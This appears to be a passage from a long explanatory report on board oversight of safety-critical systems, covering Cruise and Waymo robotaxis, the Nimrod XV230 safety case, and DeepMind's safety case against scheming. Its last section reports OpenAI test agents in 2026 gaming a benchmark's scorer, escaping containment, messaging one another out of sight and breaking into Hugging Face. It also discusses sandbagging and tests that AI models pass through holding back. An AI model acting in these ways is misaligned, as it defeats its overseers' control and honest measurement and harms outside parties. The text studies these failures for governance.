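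Much less is public about the board. The Autopian lists GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and two other GM executives, Mark Reuss and Craig Glidden, among Cruise's directors. According to Fortune, after the incidents of June 2022 GM executives including Glidden questioned whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, but Vogt dismissed the concerns. Quinn Emanuel's report traces how news of the dragging spread through Cruise almost hour by hour, but Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that it contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when Barra and the other GM directors learned of the dragging, though the directors could have read about it in Forbes from October 6.

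Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Standards for situations nobody has listed

Two industry standards cover accidents like this one, in which nothing breaks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a system's design or performance falls short in particular circumstances. Engineers who follow it sort situations by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely, then try to shrink both unsafe groups. If they know a situation is unsafe, they change the design or keep the car away from it. They search for unknown unsafe situations through simulations, reports from cars in service and long drives on varied roads. Before release, they have to argue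 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Nobody can count the unsafe situations that are still undiscovered. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. The car would then meet an unsafe situation about once every 100,000 miles, but fixing one of them would remove only a thousandth of the danger. A team could fix every problem it found for years without making the car much safer.

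Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020. It requires a safety case covering the car, its surroundings and the people who operate and maintain it. The standard lists many things that developers must address or justify leaving out. Developers must also choose measurements that will show when an assumption in the safety case is failing on the road. Cruise, for example, could have measured how often a car moved after a collision before anyone had looked at the video. A board could review that measurement every month without understanding the software.

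Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate, and US federal rules do not require companies to follow them.

### What a clean record proves

Developers often answer doubts about rare situations by citing how many miles their cars have driven safely. Suppose the chance of a failure in any mile is *p*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

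American roads have had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in recent years. To show with this confidence that an automated car has a lower death rate, a developer needs 250 million miles of driving without a death. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the developer needs nearly 400 million miles.

Cruise reported that the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. Even five million miles without a death would have shown only that the death rate was below 60 per 100 million miles, which is about 50 times the national average. Vogt was confident in the fleet's overall record, but it was too short to provide much statistical evidence about the worst accidents.

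For catastrophic failures, aircraft makers use a target of one failure in a billion hours, which is far harder to demonstrate because it takes three billion hours without a failure. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, would need about 76 years to accumulate those hours, even if all 4,488 of its cars drove day and night. Aircraft makers instead calculate such small probabilities with methods like fault trees, which are much harder to apply to a trained model.

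The formula also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, and a software update can change it. If a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, the upper limit is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If it then receives an update and drives another 20 million miles without a death, counting only the new version's miles raises the limit to 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

Disregarding all the earlier miles would usually be too strict, since most of the car stays the same. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to ordinary code affects only one function, but retraining a model adjusts many of its internal numbers at once and can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fix. Developers check for such changes by running the new version on recorded drives and in simulations, but these tests mostly cover situations they already know about. How much the earlier miles should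 count is therefore a matter of judgement, and a board should ask who made that judgement.

### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo estimates that the second reduction amounts to 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of at least 87%, if the human benchmark is right. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than human drivers on the roads they use. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped.

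The evidence about deaths is weaker. There has been at least one, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The crash was not Waymo's fault, but the company's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Even with no deaths in 270 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national average.

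Average crash rates can also hide a danger that human drivers don't pose. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but every car running the same software may make the same mistake in the same situation. This is a common-cause failure, which is why Waymo's recalls tend to cover so many cars. In 2025 Waymo recalled software because its cars had hit gates and chains, and later because they had driven past stopped school buses.

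In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past freeway ramp closure signs. The incidents took place in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

The problem came back that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV banned the freeway service, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it recalled its whole fleet twice, once for the closed lanes and once because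 cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have shown up in its crash statistics. A board that looked only at those statistics would have seen an excellent record while the cars kept entering places where people were working. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept the cars off freeways, which it could do without first working out what was wrong with the software.

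## Written safety arguments: the Nimrod aircraft and Google DeepMind's models

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965 and for offshore oil platforms since 1992, following the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. Makers of automated cars need one to meet the UL 4600 standard, and AI developers have begun to write them for their models.

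A safety case is a written argument that a system should go into use, given the hazards listed in its hazard analysis and what engineers have done about them. A director who could not check a single calculation can often follow such an argument in outline, so safety cases look like a promising way for boards to find what the experts missed. In practice, that depends on who writes and reads them. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft went through several approvals with a fatal hazard still in it. Google DeepMind's safety case for one of its AI models had much more careful readers, but they had no say in whether the company used the model.

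### The parts of the argument

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the regulator of British military flying, describes a chain from claim to argument to evidence. Two other parts matter just as much to a sceptical reader. Assumptions are what the writers take for granted, and defeaters are reasons the argument might be wrong. A safety case for the cooling system with two pumps, used earlier to explain fault trees, might look like this:

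| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The plant will lose cooling no more than once in every 100,000 times it needs it |
| Argument | Cooling stops only if both pumps fail. Each fails once in 1,000 starts, so both fail together once in a million |
| Evidence | Records of 20,000 test starts, with 20 failures |
| Assumptions | The pumps fail independently, and the tests resembled real use |
| Defeater | Both pumps draw water through one valve, which a maintenance crew might leave shut |

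The defeater undermines the argument because a shut valve can stop the cooling while both pumps are working. It does not contradict the evidence that the pumps start 999 times in 1,000. The writers could fit an alarm to the valve, find evidence that crews almost never leave it shut, or make a weaker claim. If they can do none of these, the doubt stays in the safety case, and somebody with authority has to decide whether to accept it.

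A real safety case splits its main claim into dozens of smaller ones and can include a great deal of evidence. Engineers therefore write a safety case report, which summarises the argument and refers to the rest. According to the Ministry of Defence, British defence projects also use the safety case to apply for safety approvals. The report may be the only technical account of the system that a senior official or director reads. If it omits the shut valve, that reader is unlikely to think of it.

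### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

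The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the Nimrod fire. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he agreed with the RAF's own inquiry that the fire had started in a compartment called a dry bay, which contained a duct carrying very hot air. The fuel that burned had most likely overflowed during refuelling. A valve just ahead of the bay could release fuel outside the aircraft, and that fuel could then run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. The crew could not reach the bay to fight a fire.

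The danger had built up over 20 years. The aircraft's makers fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra cooling unit to it in about 1979, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 broke. The valve released fuel and the duct carried hot air, as their designers intended. An analyst who considered how each part could fail on its own would have had trouble finding this accident. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was a similar case, because nothing in it had failed.

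But the Nimrod's analysts did have the duct on their list. Fire from it was Hazard H73 in a safety case that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, began in 2001. New regulations made such documents compulsory for military aircraft the following year. The trouble lay in what the safety case contained about the hazard:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the bay | The bay had neither |
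| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flights, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

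Finding these errors required no special expertise. A mechanic could have looked in the bay for a fire extinguisher, and any crew member who used the air conditioning could have corrected the second row. But the engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had no part in writing the safety case. Few of them knew it existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester. As at Moerdijk and Boeing, people in the organisation had the relevant knowledge, but those compiling the official analysis did not collect it.

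### How the safety case won approval

The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Integrated Project Team for the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to give independent advice. All three had a chance to examine hazard H73 more closely.

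BAE's analysts left 40% of the hazards "open" (still to be dealt with) and 30% "unclassified" (without a risk rating). Some, including H73, were both. For many open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, concluded that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

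QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and then approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person with little supervision, and it signed the work off without reading the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that this happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

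The project team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". George Baber, the team's leader, later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as improbable. According to Army Technology, Baber said the grade should have been higher, which would have required the team to take further action.

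In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured. The project team could have reconsidered H73 then. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call".

People at all these stages believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew. A long record is weak evidence about rare accidents, as the arithmetic for automated cars shows. This record was also out of date, because the aircraft was getting older and the RAF had begun using it much more heavily and refuelling it in flight.

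### The missing oversight above the project team

Very little of this reached anyone more senior. A chapter of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how the Ministry of Defence had dismantled much of its oversight by then. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, ended full airworthiness audits, and removed a layer of senior officers above Baber in the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned". The organisation that supported aircraft in service had orders to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior officer told the review that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to master their budgets.

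In 1998 an RAF review team warned of the general danger, though not of the duct. It reported that Nimrod crews and mechanics were overstretched, and asked for very attentive management of an ageing fleet. Notes of a meeting about the report describe these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Yet crew-room opinions were about the best lead a senior official could have had on what was wrong with the Nimrod.

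A senior official with ten minutes to review the safety case in 2004 could have asked what share of the hazards were still open. The answer, 40%, would be alarming for any machine. Asking which mechanics had read the safety case would have been just as productive. Questions about ducts and valves would probably have led nowhere, since the written answers were wrong. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can prove that, but it seems likely because the errors were so easy to check.

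### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had become long, obscure documents that consultants wrote to show compliance. Auditors mostly checked whether people had followed the right process. Many writers argued that a system was safe when they should have been looking for reasons it might not be. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same complaints years earlier. One witness there said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

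In the same speech, Haddon-Cave recommends an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, on common traps in safety cases. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final, when they can no longer accept finding a serious problem. Another is that diagrams can make a weak argument look thorough. Kelly's own field uses large charts of linked claims, and Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long.

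Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write short safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave. The new name does not seem to have lasted, since the manual of the Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up in response to his review, still calls them safety cases. The authority found that safety cases were still too often a store of evidence with no argument connecting it.

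### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerned scheming, a form of misalignment in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so the researchers argued that this one lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

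The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it performed poorly on tests designed to measure them.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows, since lacking either ability would be enough. The argument therefore seems to have a backup, like the second pump, but a single flaw could spoil both sets of tests, which would be a common-cause failure. For instance, the model might do worse on tests in general than it could in real use. If the first step is false, no test result can support the conclusion.

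### How the outside review worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by a team from one university and two organisations that work on AI safety and governance. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they worked from public documents.

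Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns, so that they would not all settle on the same ones. They then examined its purpose and scope together and described the system it covered. They worked out how a model inside Google might cause severe harm without relying on DeepMind's account. Two of them checked every step of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, to counter the bias of a safety case's own writers. QinetiQ, which had a similar role on the Nimrod, took none of these steps.

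### What was missing and what was sound

The reviewers could not find several things that they would expect in an established safety industry:

- **The decision.** It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.
- **The harm.** The safety case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.
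- **The system.** They could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- **The surroundings.** The claim applied to "internal deployment", but Google has about 185,000 employees, and the safety case did not specify who would use the model, for what, or under what oversight.
- **The hazard analysis.** DeepMind had published no full list of hazards or of the safety requirements that followed from them.
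- **An expiry date.** Nothing indicated how long the claim would stay true or what would end it.
- **The remaining risk.** DeepMind listed defeaters of its own, but did not estimate how likely they were or explain why the risk was acceptable.

Some of this material may exist unpublished inside Google. The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as an experiment. Even so, a director at Google's parent company would need most of the material before relying on the safety case's conclusion.

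The reviewers' most interesting objection was to the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm to a company from within, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do the same. The reviewers cited two accidents in which one bad change got through ordinary checks and caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

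These examples weaken DeepMind's premise that human oversight is enough, but they do not quite refute it. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were also mistakes, and someone intending harm might not get through the same checks as easily. But DeepMind had supported the premise with little more than an analogy to employees. The reviewers added that the analogy is weak because AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to check.

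They were less critical of the tests. To weigh a result, they asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without some ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 10% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure that the ability was absent should be about 90% sure after seeing a failure (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10)). If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the test is unlike real work or because the model holds back, the same result should make that person only about 66% sure.

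The reviewers gave no numbers of their own, because estimates would have been too subjective. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, for example that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked this ability in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

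The reviewers also praised much of the safety case. Its main claim was clear and sensibly avoided the need to prove what goals the model had. The tests were thoughtful, and DeepMind had released them for others to use. The safety case was more open about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing an AI model. The reviewers attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind, whose decision to publish had made their review possible.

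### Why trained models are harder to argue about

When the Nimrod's safety case was approved, people failed to read it properly and to be candid about it, and the same could happen at any AI company. The engineering lessons apply less well to AI, because there is much less evidence to support a safety case for a learned system.

Anyone who doubted the Nimrod's safety case could check it against the design drawings or the aircraft itself. A trained model has no full specification to check against, because its developers choose the data and the training method and then have to find out how the resulting model behaves. DeepMind's tests recorded what the model did on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked an ability. Drawing on work by Bloomfield and Rushby, the reviewers argued that such tests cannot by themselves give enough assurance for a decision with very high stakes.

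A model also has no parts with known failure rates. The estimate for the Nimrod's fuel couplings was badly wrong, but the RAF had the maintenance records to correct it. A large model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and none has its own failure rate that an analyst could enter in a fault tree. Testers can measure how often the whole model goes wrong, but measuring rare failures takes an enormous number of trials. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so using one copy to check another gives less protection than it appears to.

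Developers may discover a model's abilities after training, or after users connect it to new tools. Some abilities that would undermine DeepMind's safety case are also commercially useful, since a model that understands its situation makes a better assistant. The reviewers regarded this as a fundamental concern because the safety case depends on the model lacking these abilities, while the developer will be working to add them.

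Safety arguments quickly go out of date when a system is updated. The Nimrod's makers introduced the fatal combination in three changes about ten years apart, and even so the analysts failed to see how the changes fitted together. AI companies replace their models far more often. DeepMind tests at intervals and sets its warning thresholds low. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. That assumption is reasonable if abilities grow steadily, but it would fail if they jumped suddenly. The outside review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the published description of the model it concerned.

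The last difference is that a model may behave differently under test, which has no close parallel in a machine. A fuel coupling leaks at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. If a model performs below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging, repeating the test will only make people more confident in the wrong answer. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Boeing's reliance on test pilots' reaction times was a milder form of the same problem.

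### Assurance 2.0 and the reader's understanding

The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, also took part in the review. Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. In Assurance 2.0, a team writing a safety case first builds the positive argument, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and finally assesses the risk from any doubts it cannot remove. The team aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

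That is a demanding standard. DeepMind's safety case did not meet it, and probably no current safety case for a powerful AI model would. The standard is still useful to a board because it turns a vague sense that an argument is incomplete into a list of specific doubts, and a director can ask who has dealt with each one.

Assurance 2.0 mainly improves the argument. It doesn't prevent someone from signing the argument without understanding it, as happened with the Nimrod. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) proposed assessing the decision maker's understanding as well. In the past, they reason, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system, because nobody could have written it otherwise. AI tools can now produce a coherent document that no human understands, and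 developers are under pressure to decide quickly.

The proposal has two parts. The first is a document that sets out what there is to understand and why that is enough for the decision. Its writers must check that the argument is coherent, rests on facts, and agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. They also list their "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. For example, if engineers treat two pumps as fully independent, the safety case should show that this simplification is close enough to the truth.

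The second part is a personal statement in which the decision maker claims to understand the matter well enough to make a particular decision. The claim covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the decision is framed that way. The decision maker must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view when new evidence arrives. They must also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. Even a feeling of unease is a reason to look for a defeater.

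QinetiQ's representative at the Nimrod meeting could not have honestly signed such a statement. Most directors could not either, at least for a large AI model, although the proposal lets people defer to others when they have good grounds.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. They played the roles themselves and found that having to justify their understanding made them change the system and the safety argument. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. They designed tests of a decision maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a director who understands from one who has been coached well.

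Companies may have another reason to resist. In the second Boeing lawsuit, directors were protected partly by the lack of evidence that they knew what certain regulatory letters were about. A signed statement of what a director understood and what made them uneasy is the sort of evidence a plaintiff would want. The statement could also become one more form to complete, which is how the Nimrod's safety case went wrong.

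### The case for using them anyway

Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases but called them "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, partly because the alternative is weak. Until the 1970s, British regulators mostly wrote detailed rules for each industry, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. A safety case requires the company that runs the system, and knows it best, to show that it is safe. That seems even more appropriate for AI, because a detailed rule about one generation of models may be irrelevant to the next.

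A safety case also gives critics an argument to challenge. AI companies often publish long tables of test scores, but a score does not commit the company to any conclusion. DeepMind's researchers wrote down a claim and its premises, so six part-time outsiders could show which premise was weakest. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases for its models.

The best objection to safety cases is that a bad one can be worse than none. The Nimrod's safety case listed a fire suppression system that did not exist, and the Military Aviation Authority thinks this could have discouraged people from looking harder at the hazard. Haddon-Cave warned that a safety case can become a "comfort blanket". An AI model's safety case may be even more comforting, because so few people can contradict it.

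A sensible board would approve only what the evidence supports. The tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave moderate support to a narrow claim. That could justify a similarly limited approval, such as letting named teams use the model with specified tools for a few months and withdrawing permission if certain behaviour appears. It would not justify connecting the model to all of Google's systems. Directors don't need to understand how the tests work to check whether the permission requested goes beyond the claim.

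Directors can also ask the company's own engineers which part of the argument they trust least. The outside reviewers recommend this question, though they prefer to form their own opinion before hearing the answer. One round of review took them about four months of work in total, and they left open whether reviewers could ever work fast enough for companies in a hurry to release their products.

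## OpenAI's board safety committee and the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left an environment the company believed was isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

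OpenAI's board safety committee had unusually strong powers. It could stop the release of a model even if the model met the company's own safety limits. But OpenAI was only testing the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, and it never intended to release the one that did most of the damage.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. The committee's first members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own management. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he left the committee that September.

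Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The Decoder listed the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Senior managers were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

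A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and it still does. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, whose directors the nonprofit appoints. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

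- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information it regularly gets.
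- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal set out a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the job covered the whole range of problems that widely used AI systems raise, not just threats to human existence.

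Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its questions had held up other models many times. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony as encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

### From the first message to the technical report

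The models were working as agents, meaning that each copy carried out a task on its own using software tools. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report and the company's public statements:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this, and the messages |
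| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents overload the shared service and it fails. Responders find signs that someone had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
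| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
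| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility and says it is briefing the committee |
| July 24 | OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its review |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as the technical report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack, running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copying four private collections of its source code. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other systems. OpenAI said that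 none of this affected its customers' data.

### What the models were trying to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the others.

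OpenAI first said, in July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. But METR and Redwood read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could deceive it. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, but they worried that the software would reject those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's own version of the software did not make the check the agents feared, so the attack did not improve their scores.

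This was misalignment, because the agents pursued a high score when OpenAI wanted an honest measure of their ability. OpenAI traced it partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. Some training tasks had faults that blocked the intended solution, and models sometimes earned the reward by tampering with their surroundings instead, though nobody at OpenAI had written a rule telling them to. In a later review, OpenAI found that such behaviour and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run for the main model.

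Some agents concluded that the activity was unethical and refused to take part. A different agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it worked. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could use a shared internal service that did, and they found flaws in it that its maker did not know about. The service also let agents in supposedly separate tests leave messages for one another. The barrier around the tests and the barriers between them therefore shared a weakness, and the agents got through both. This was a common-cause failure like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, where a single flood reached nearly all the generators.

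OpenAI also assumed that each agent would work alone, as the test called for. But it had trained its models to cooperate in other settings, and it believes the habit carried over. An analyst who estimated the danger from one agent, even a highly skilled one, would have missed what hundreds could do by sharing discoveries.

A third assumption was that models under test needed fewer safeguards than models in use. OpenAI had good reason to remove some safeguards, since a test cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack. But OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests, although doing so would not have distorted the results. It had concentrated its monitoring on training and on its staff's use of models, which it considered the riskiest activities.

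OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in this test when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Both figures are the company's own, and it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring may be worse at detecting a different kind of failure.

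Anthropic had a simpler failure that summer. Between July 30 and September 9 it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, whereas the barrier Anthropic's staff had described to the models did not exist. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, while some of OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records to fool the scoring software. A director could have guarded against Anthropic's mistake by asking who had checked,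 from inside each test, that it could not reach the internet.

### Who had noticed

OpenAI staff had seen the two main elements of the incident, agents exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet, about six weeks before the break-in. Probably nobody predicted the whole sequence of events, though, and OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

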